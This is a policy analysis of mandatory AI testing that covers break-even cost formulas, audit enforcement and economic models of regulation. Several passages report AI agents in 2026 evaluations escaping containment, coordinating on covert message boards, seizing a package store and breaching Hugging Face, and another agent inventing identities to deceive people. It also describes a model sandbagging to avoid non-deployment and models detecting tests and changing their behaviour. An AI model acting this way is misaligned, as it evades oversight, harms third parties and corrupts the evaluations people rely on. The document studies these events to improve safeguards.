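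A regulator could avoid many of these problems with a randomised trial, choosing at random which products get an outside evaluation and then comparing the incidents. But if evaluation cut the share of products with a serious incident from 5% to 2.5%, the trial would need about 900 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 1,800, is more than the number of AI medical devices now on the American market and far more than the number of frontier models.

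Investigators can instead study each incident in more detail. Suppose they judge that a proposed test would have found the fault in eight of 20 serious incidents. If developers fix half of the faults they hear about, the test would have prevented about four incidents, or 20%. This estimate relies on judgement, and hindsight makes faults look easier to find than they were. The investigators should therefore run the test on the version of the system that failed, using evaluators who do not know what happened. They also need to check whether the test would have been run in time, because even a perfect evaluation just before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

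## Recognising evaluation that misleads or does harm

Hugging Face was breached during an evaluation, so an estimate of the harm that testing prevents has to subtract the harm that testing causes. Tests can also do harm through false assurance, which is confidence created by a test or audit that could not have found a system's fault. For example, if a hospital stops checking a system's decisions because the system passed a test that could not have found its main fault, the hospital's patients are worse off than if nobody had tested the system.

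### When the test causes the harm

OpenAI was using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI has since published a technical report that gives the sequence of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a message for other agents in a shared store of software packages |
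| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about the same time |
| 27 June | An alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package store failed, and OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
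| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it to the breach |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

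Badly chosen tasks were one cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. METR found that some tasks were impossible by mistake, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents soon worked out the expected answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which did not improve their scores.

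Weak containment was another cause. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

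Like OpenAI's tests, Anthropic's reached real systems. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Code from one model ran on 15 systems. METR is investigating these incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An ITPro headline attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by the testing firm Irregular. If that is correct, one contractor's mistake can affect several developers.

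Government tests carry the same risk. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, a Turkish news report, describes a British AI Security Institute test in which an Anthropic agent invented online identities to persuade people to accept harmful code. Human reviewers noticed and stopped it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the institute had given it open internet access with its safeguards off, which the institute describes as routine.

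OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after these incidents, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit from California. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the 80 incidents in the complaint are cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which would be $200,000 per defendant if each incident counted once. It also wants court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI told CBS News in response that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. Penalties may encourage better containment, but they could also discourage companies from reporting incidents if the reports become the main evidence against them.

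### Whether testing created the danger

On one reading, the tests created the danger. OpenAI removed safeguards, set tasks that may have had no solution and let the agents keep trying. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

On the other reading, the tests exposed a danger that would have appeared later in ordinary use. The behaviour began in training, before the ExploitGym runs of June and July. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to get around its internet restrictions. Cancelling every cybersecurity test would not have prevented that attempt. A 100-fold reduction is also less reassuring if a released model does 100 times as many comparable tasks, because the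 expected number of incidents would not change.

The second reading better explains where the tendency came from, though the first better explains why it did so much damage. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model, so the danger would probably have appeared next in the company's internal use. The incident is therefore a strong reason to contain tests of dangerous abilities, but a poor reason to stop running them.

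Before approving such a test, an auditor should check whether the environment has any route to the internet, whether every task has a solution, and whether someone has the authority to stop the run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A law could set a similar rule, which should apply to outside testers as well as developers.

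OpenAI's earlier estimate was that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. At that rate, monitoring a week-long test that uses $200,000 of computing would cost $40,000. Having one person on duty around the clock at $150 an hour would cost another $25,200. The total of about $65,000 is roughly a sixth of the $400,000 or so in computing credits that METR used just to investigate the July incident.

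### When a model recognises the test

Apollo Research (2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely. A model might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or pretend to be more cooperative than it is. eWeek's *AI Caught ‘Scheming’ on Ethics Test* describes an early example from March 2025. During a test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned that a high biology score would prevent its deployment and wrote several wrong answers. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of ethics and decided to answer correctly.

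Measurements of how often models mention being evaluated vary widely. In that version of the test, the model did so in 33% of cases. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, gives a rate of only 1–2% for the same model and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The rates depend on how artificial the test looks, so they cannot all describe one fixed property of a model. They also exclude cases where a model recognises the test but doesn't say so.

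The problem has grown since then. When Apollo tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it found no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further work, as quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. OpenAI made a similar statement in early December, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

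The earlier example of an independent test shows how this changes the meaning of a pass. The test passed 95 of 100 good systems and 10 of 100 bad ones, so a pass raised a buyer's confidence from 50% to about 90%. Suppose that bad systems sometimes recognise the test and always behave well when they do:

| Share of tests that bad systems recognise | Bad systems that pass, out of 100 | Buyer's confidence after a pass |
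|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 90% |
| 20% | 28 | 77% |
| 50% | 55 | 63% |
| 90% | 91 | 51% |

At 90%, the pass is almost worthless. Running more trials would not help if the model recognises all of them, because the rule of three assumes that trials represent real use. A failed test keeps more of its value. If bad systems recognise half of the tests, a failure still lowers the buyer's confidence from 50% to 10%.

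Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in an evaluation, and they continued after they had the answers because of how they reasoned about the scorer. Some agents refused to take part, but none of this shows how the same models would behave when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet.

Researchers can measure part of the effect by changing the model internally so that it is less likely to treat a situation as a test. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour rises when researchers do this and falls when they strengthen the model's awareness of being tested. A law could require developers to publish both the ordinary result and the result with awareness suppressed. If a model acted covertly in 1% of ordinary tests and 3% of tests with awareness suppressed, a regulator should base its decision on the 3%. Running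 every test twice would roughly double the computation required, and outside evaluators would need access to the model's internal workings.

More realistic tests would also help, but they can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that responsibly testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, far more than the roughly €216,000 that The Future Society budgeted for three months of external evaluation. The evaluator said one AI company had suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper and more realistic, but it would expose other people's systems to the kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered.

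Evaluators can reduce this conflict by building closed copies of real systems, with realistic data and working tools. Inconsistencies in the copy may still reveal to the model that it is being tested, so a pass should not be the only safeguard. O'Brien recommends in *Evaluation Awareness* that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, standardise access for outside evaluators and strengthen safeguards after release. Keeping reasoning readable has a drawback if it prevents developers from training models more efficiently. Monitoring after release is probably the most useful of these measures for ordinary products, because it covers what the model does outside tests.

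### When the test comes too late

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. The most severe risks may come from a company's internal use of a model long before its release. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A finished model may also recognise that it is being tested.

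Apollo is right about the model that drove the attack, since OpenAI never planned to release it. Even mandatory reports on internal use can come too late if they are infrequent. The attack ended on 13 July, 62 days after the first message on 12 May, while California's default reporting interval is three months.

Late tests can still give some warning. METR had already found in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, cheated unusually often. A regulator could have treated that finding as a reason to inspect how OpenAI contained its agents.

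Scoring can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found an answer, so an agent that cheated could have passed. A regulator who saw only the scores would not have known about the attack. Evaluators can address this by counting any unauthorised action as a failure, however good the answer is.

To catch problems earlier, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine training itself, at three levels of access:

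- **Intermediate versions.** Evaluators test copies of the model saved during training, or the developer runs the evaluators' tests and returns the results.
- **Training data.** Evaluators inspect the examples, tasks and rewards that shape the model, and what it did during training.
- **Decisions.** The developer records what went wrong during training and how it responded, and evaluators review the record.

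Apollo reasons that a model could develop an aim during training and then learn to conceal it. The final version would escape detection only if it avoided obvious misbehaviour whenever people were watching and its reasoning was too obscure to reveal the aim. An earlier version might show the aim more openly. Apollo says it is very uncertain how often this would happen. It also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to benefit from demand for them.

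The July incident offers some support. In its later review, OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe their environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. An evaluator who compared versions from that run might have noticed the increase.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, which it had without any new test. One team saw disallowed internet access in late May, and a month later the staff on call advised that a run need not stop. Leaders handling the July outage did not know how important the message board was. Testing earlier helps only if the result reaches someone who can stop the run. A law could therefore require developers to record each decision to continue after a serious alert and name the person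 responsible.

The UK AI Security Institute suggests testing whenever the risk may have changed meaningfully, such as when a model in training exceeds the best previous results or when a released system gets new tools. This seems better than a fixed calendar, which can require a test when nothing has changed and miss a sudden jump in risk.

Apollo expects evaluation not to delay releases, because evaluators can work while training continues. If they spent 80 hours on each of five intermediate versions of a model, the 400 hours would cost $60,000, plus computing and the developer's own staff time. Halting training in response to a finding would cost much more.

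Secrecy is the bigger problem. According to Apollo Research, a developer can protect data that is valuable only in bulk by keeping the analysis on its own machines, but usually relies on confidentiality agreements to protect methods that an evaluator could remember. A legislator could start by requiring tests that developers run for evaluators, which reveal the least, and require deeper access once pilots on older training runs have shown that it is useful.

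### When the audit has no bite

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent bias audit every year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt or breaking the law.

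Enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department also relied largely on complaints, but a rejected candidate is unlikely to know that software was involved or that an audit should exist.

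Even a published audit may change nothing, because Local Law 144 does not require a tool to achieve any particular result. A tool with a poor result can stay in use unless it breaks another law. Candidates who have heard that the city audits hiring software may wrongly assume that someone has made sure it is fair.

The city could require every large employer to file a short statement of whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. If this took two hours at $150 an hour, it would cost each employer $300, or about $117,000 for all 391. Inspectors could then check 40 statements at random, without waiting for complaints. At ten hours each, that would cost another $60,000. Requiring a minimum result for fairness would cost more, since some employers would have to replace their software.

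Audits of frontier developers could fail in a similar way, because many audits will check whether a company follows its own published framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

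Vague promises are the main problem for an auditor. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise by holding one meeting, so its auditor could truthfully report full compliance. None of the twelve companies reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero for involving internal auditors.

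These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one that promises more. Stelling and her colleagues did this work at SaferAI, which had rated frameworks before. They acknowledge that the scoring is subjective and think low scores may be natural in such a young field. Some of the frameworks have probably changed since the assessment.

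However, a company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so the criteria are not impossibly strict. A law could require the most important of these practices, including measurable risk thresholds, a named person with the power to stop a release, and a public explanation whenever a company weakens a commitment. If these requirements doubled the 400 extra hours in the earlier example of writing a framework, they would add $60,000 to the first-year cost.

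An auditor that also has a large partnership with the lab it assesses has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Banning such business would leave fewer auditors to choose from, which might raise their fees, but it would remove this conflict of interest.

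Strict commitments could cost a developer more than the staff time needed to write them. A fixed threshold could force a developer to stop training over a risk that turns out to be minor, and in the earlier example a 30-day halt cost about $296 million. Legislators could let a developer change a threshold if it publishes its evidence and the regulator agrees. This would give the developer some flexibility while still giving the auditor a definite rule to check.

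## Weighing costs against benefits

A requirement is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. For a rule that makes developers test a model before release, the condition is

*p* × *s* × *a* × *L* > *C* + *D* + *F*

where, for a single model:

- *p* is the chance that the model has a serious fault.
- *s* is the chance that the test finds the fault.
- *a* is the chance that the finding leads to an effective fix.
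- *L* is the average harm that the fix would prevent. A fault with a 10% chance of doing $10 billion of damage counts as $1 billion.
- *C* is the compliance cost.
- *D* is the delay cost.
- *F* is the expected cost of false alarms.

Estimates of a rule's costs and benefits should include only what the rule adds. If the developer would have found the fault anyway, or an attacker could do the same damage with another model, the rule prevents less harm.

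Suppose compliance costs $5 million, delay costs $100 million (close to the earlier estimate for a 30-day wait), and the test finds half of all serious faults with no false alarms. The table uses two values for *a*, 0.9 and 0.14. The lower value is the share of significant findings for which Casper and his colleagues found a documented public response. It is a pessimistic bound, because companies may fix faults without announcing it.

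If *L* is $1 billion and *a* is 0.9, the rule's benefits exceed its costs when *p*, the share of models with a serious fault, is above 105 / (0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000), or 23%.

| Harm that a fix prevents | Delay cost | Break-even *p* if *a* is 0.9 | Break-even *p* if *a* is 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | 23% | Cannot pay |
| $1 billion | None | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | 0.23% | 1.5% |
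| $100 billion | None | 0.01% | 0.07% |

In the top right cell, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits even if every model had a serious fault, because it would prevent only $70 million of harm per model at a cost of $105 million.

Paperwork has little effect on these results when there is a delay. Doubling the compliance cost to $10 million raises the 23% only to 24%, while removing the delay lowers it to 1.1%. Raising *a* from 0.14 to 0.9 cuts every break-even figure to less than a sixth. Shortening the delay and making developers respond would therefore improve this rule more than reducing paperwork. When a rule causes no delay, paperwork matters more because it is the whole cost.

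### False alarms and false assurance

Let *f* be the chance that a sound model fails the test and *K* the cost each time. The expected cost of false alarms is then

*F* = (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*.

Suppose 10% of sound models fail, and each waits another 30 days, at a cost of $100 million, while the developer shows that nothing is wrong. With *L* at $1 billion and *a* at 0.9, these false alarms raise the break-even chance from 23% to 25% for the rule with a 30-day wait, and roughly triple it, from 1.1% to 3.3%, for the otherwise cheap rule without one.

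False assurance reduces the benefit. If users become careless after a model passes, and the faults the test missed do 20% more harm as a result, the 23% rises to 30%.

A test may also be worst at finding the most harmful faults. Suppose 90% of the harm comes from faults that the test finds 10% of the time, and the rest from faults that it finds 90% of the time. Weighted by harm, *s* is 0.18 instead of 0.5, and the break-even chance rises from 23% to 65%. Evaluators should therefore plant severe and subtle faults, as well as easy ones, when they measure how much a test finds.

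### Testing, liability and honest disagreement

The formula treats the developer's response as a fixed number, but a developer that has to pay for harm has more reason to prevent it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that chooses how novel its system will be, where more novel systems have more uncertain effects on other people. In this model, requiring approval is not enough, because the developer still has an incentive to build systems that are too risky. Liability alone works if the developer can pay for all the harm, but not if the law limits what it can lose. Mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when tests are cheap.

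Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) have since revised the paper and changed its recommendation. In the new model, the developer already has a system and may honestly expect it to do less harm than the regulator expects. Suppose each user gains $100, and each person's use does harm to others, which the regulator estimates at $150 and the developer at $40. Liability doesn't stop the release, because the developer expects to pay only $40 per user. A tax set in advance could stop it. But to set a tax that produces the right amount of testing, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

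The best policy in this model is a trial with a limited number of users, after which the regulator approves the system or has it withdrawn. The trial should be larger when the information is more valuable and smaller when each extra user is likely to do more harm. If the regulator expected only $60 of harm per user, it should allow full release at once.

This result depends on the regulator being able to withdraw the system after the trial. If release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the regulator can only allow or forbid it. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a trial has no fixed cost. They measure welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so their economic model cannot show that a regulator judges risk better than a developer. If the developer in the example is right about the $40, the trial only delays a useful system.

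Liability also has costs. Gans (2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. But Gans also finds that liability and other measures applied after the fact outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Gans disagrees with Guerreiro and colleagues mainly about how well developers judge their own risks. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well if developers know much more than regulators but largely agree with them about the danger, and if courts can enforce damages.

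The record from 2026 is a reason to doubt developers' judgement, at least in new situations. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a test run. Nothing suggests they expected a breach, so a larger penalty might not have changed their advice.

### Waiting while people learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may prove dangerous. In their model, some sectors cannot stop using the technology after a disaster. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, so it is best to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others later.

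In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after 20. Damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

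In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power, while most of the benefits lie far in the future and a short wait loses little of them. But if the possible damage in a sector is small compared with what the technology produces there, faster growth favours faster adoption.

Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that differ by sector, or with a rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. They warn that the results depend on their assumptions, and that the figure of 40 to 60 years is an illustration, not a forecast.

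The assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not they use the technology is especially important, because if they learn mostly through use, they learn little by waiting. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a page on the website of the journal Economic Policy, summarises Gans's argument that a pause makes sense mainly if people can learn about the harms during it.

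Experience supports both views. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the main model involved, so researchers could study that danger without public use. But recalls of the high-risk medical devices described earlier typically came years after approval. A legislator who proposes a delay should say what somebody will test during it and what result would end it, because a 30-day wait without any testing holds up a release and brings no benefit.

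### How much to spend against a catastrophe

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, the figure American government agencies typically use. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

Jones derives a simple expression for the best share of GDP to spend, *x*:

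*x* / (1 − *x*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

He measures effectiveness as the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and tentatively assumes it is at least 0.01%. He assumes the risk is 1% and values a person's remaining life at 180 times their yearly consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by 180 gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending almost 2% of GDP every year.

His full model gives a much larger figure, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It assumes that spending could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The average best amount was 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, spending nothing would be best if spending were only a fifth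 as effective as in his main case.

None of this depends on valuing future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jones makes a good case for finding out whether safety spending works, but his model cannot justify a particular testing rule. His effectiveness term plays the same role as *s* × *a* in the break-even formula, and nobody has measured either for an AI catastrophe. A larger *L* does not make a test worth paying for if the test cannot find the fault or nobody fixes what it finds. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give the exact right amount to spend.

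### Objections to deciding this way

Nobody knows *p*, because the number of serious faults found so far depends on how hard people looked, and a new model may differ from earlier ones. But a legislator often only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. Suppose experts agree only that *p* is between 2% and 20%. If *L* is $1 billion and *a* is 0.9, the benefits of a rule that causes no delay exceed its costs across the whole range, while those of a rule that adds 30 days don't exceed its costs anywhere in it. If *L* is $100 billion, the benefits of both rules exceed their costs throughout the range. The experts could then stop arguing about *p* and concentrate on how much harm a fault could do.

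This leads to a more serious problem, which is that unlikely but extreme losses can dominate the result. Suppose a fault does $1 billion of damage in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $10 trillion in the other. The average is about $11 billion, and the break-even chance for the rule with a 30-day wait falls from 23% to about 2%. Roughly 90% of the benefit comes from the extreme case. If that case occurred once in 10,000 times instead, the break-even chance would be 12%, and we could not tell from experience so far which figure is right.

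Extreme benefits can distort the result in the other direction. Jones notes that, in his earlier work, fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. An analyst who counts an unlikely catastrophe should therefore also count an unlikely cure that a delay would postpone, and can show the result with and without these extreme cases. The case for a rule is strong if its benefits exceed its costs without them, but legislators should be told if the result depends on a guess about them.

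Costs are also easier to count than benefits. A company knows what it paid its auditor, but there is no record of what a prevented cyberattack would have cost. Analysts who leave out anything they can't price will therefore tend to reject useful rules. The break-even calculation reduces this bias because it shows how large the missing benefit would have to be to justify the rule's costs.

The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses without accounting for who bears them. If a rule costs a developer and its customers $105 million and prevents $90 million of harm to people who never used the model, it fails the test. A legislator could reasonably adopt it anyway, because the people it protects did not agree to take the risk. The calculation should therefore come with a list of who bears the costs and who benefits.

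*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies.

The formula omits the value of that evidence. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 40%, and *L* is $1 billion. A 30-day review would lose about $100 million per model in the first case and gain $75 million in the second, so on average it is not worth adopting. If incident reports revealed which case was true, the government could adopt the review only in the second case, for an average gain of $37.5 million per model. Real reports would be less conclusive, but even a small part of that gain could cover the cost of reporting.

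### Thresholds, safety cases and precaution

Legislators could avoid repeating the cost-benefit calculation for each model by setting a fixed risk threshold, as Anthropic's draft federal bill does. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it could foresee near-term damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

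A threshold like this is predictable and limits officials' discretion, but it can produce odd results. A model certain to cause $900 million in damage would not meet the financial test, while one with a small chance of causing $1.1 billion might. The two tests also put different values on harm. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, half the financial threshold. As Baker Botts describes it, the draft specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely. A clearer threshold would state both, such as at least a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage within a year.

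A safety case instead requires the developer to set out a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This works well for systems that change quickly, because the developer can choose evidence that suits the system. It also makes the party with the most information responsible for justifying a low *p*. But a developer can write a persuasive case for an unsafe system, so a reviewer needs the skill and access to challenge it. Someone also still has to decide how safe the system must be.

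A precautionary rule forbids release until someone shows that a system is safe. This makes most sense when the harm would be severe and irreversible, as with the release of weights that could help someone make a biological weapon. Applying the rule to everything would be very expensive, because tests cannot rule out every dangerous ability. In the earlier example, delaying the improvement by a year would cost $1.2 billion. Precaution therefore works better for a few named abilities than for whole models.

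### How federal review would treat the calculation

American federal agencies have to compare costs and benefits before issuing a major rule, and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the comparison. Congress does not have to do this when it passes a law, so it could pass the SAFE AI Act without such an analysis, but the Commerce Department would probably need one for any major rules it wrote to carry out the Act.

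Agencies do not have to put a price on every benefit. When important benefits are hard to quantify, federal guidance known as Circular A-4 recommends a threshold analysis. Like the break-even calculation, this works out how large those benefits would have to be to justify the costs.

Reviewers would also expect the agency to discount future harm. At the 3% and 7% rates that federal analysts have long used, $1 billion of damage ten years from now counts as $744 million or $508 million today. The 23% in the first example would rise to 31% or 46%. Discounting weakens the case for a rule against distant harm, so the agency needs to explain when it expects the harm to happen.

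Companies can challenge the final rule in court, where a judge can strike it down as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency gave no good reason for its choices. An agency that used 14% for *a* without explaining why it chose a pessimistic bound would be open to that challenge. Judges have generally accepted debatable assumptions if the agency gave reasons for them, though courts have recently become less deferential to agencies.

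Even a good cost-benefit analysis may have little influence. Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule, and a president who strongly wants a rule can usually get it through review. A president can also cap the total cost of new rules, as President Trump did in his first term. Such a cap can stop a rule whose benefits exceed its costs.

### Comparing designs

The table compares five designs, with *L* at $1 billion and *s* at 0.5. It assumes that developers fix half of the faults they hear about, or 90% if the law requires them to respond. The duty to respond costs $120,000, as in the earlier example. A review that runs alongside other release work adds five days, at a cost of about $16 million.

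| Design | Total cost per model | Share of findings fixed | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day wait | $105 million | 50% | 42% |
| 30-day wait, with a duty to respond | $105.1 million | 90% | 23% |
| Review that adds 5 days | $21 million | 50% | 8.4% |
| Review that adds 5 days, with a duty to respond | $21.1 million | 90% | 4.7% |
| Audit with no wait, with a duty to respond | $5.1 million | 90% | 1.1% |

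**Time-limited review.** Cutting the added delay to five days helps more than the duty to respond, though the two work best together. A deadline does not guarantee the shorter delay, because the review may still start late. Too short a deadline will also lower *s*.

**Audits with a duty to respond.** The audit looks cheapest in the table partly because it is assumed to find as many faults as a test before release. But an annual audit may take place after a fault has caused harm. If it finds only 20% of faults in time, its break-even chance rises from 1.1% to 2.8%, still lower than for any of the reviews that cause delay.

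**Tiers by size.** Suppose a small developer's model has a delay cost of $1 million and could do $10 million of harm, each a hundredth of the figure for a large developer's model. If compliance still costs $5 million, the rule's benefits cannot exceed its costs even when *a* is 0.9. But if the small developer's model could do $1 billion of harm, the break-even chance is only 1.3%. A size threshold therefore works only if size is a reasonable guide to danger. Anthropic proposed rules that would apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply would be exempt.

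Testing a random quarter of models cuts both the costs and the direct benefits by three-quarters, so the break-even chance stays the same. Sampling improves the ratio of benefits to costs if developers prepare every model more carefully because any of them might be chosen, or if the regulator can identify the riskier ones. Suppose two models in 20 have serious faults and both are among the five that look most dangerous. Testing those five raises *p* from 10% to 40%, enough to justify even the 30-day wait with a duty to respond. As with human review, the regulator should still test a few of the others at random.

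An expiry date limits the losses from a bad rule. Suppose a rule is equally likely to gain or lose $50 million a year. If it runs for ten years, the expected gain is zero. If it expires after three years and legislators renew it only if it works, the expected gain over the ten years is $175 million, because the rule is equally likely to gain $500 million over ten years or lose $150 million over three.

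This requires evidence that can distinguish a good rule from a bad one within three years. Records of faults found, repairs confirmed and days of delay can probably do that, though a count of catastrophes cannot, so the rule should require those records from the start. Legislators also have to be able to renew the rule in time, because the expected gain would fall back to zero if a deadlocked Congress let every rule lapse. One remedy is to let the reporting duties continue while the more expensive duties expire.
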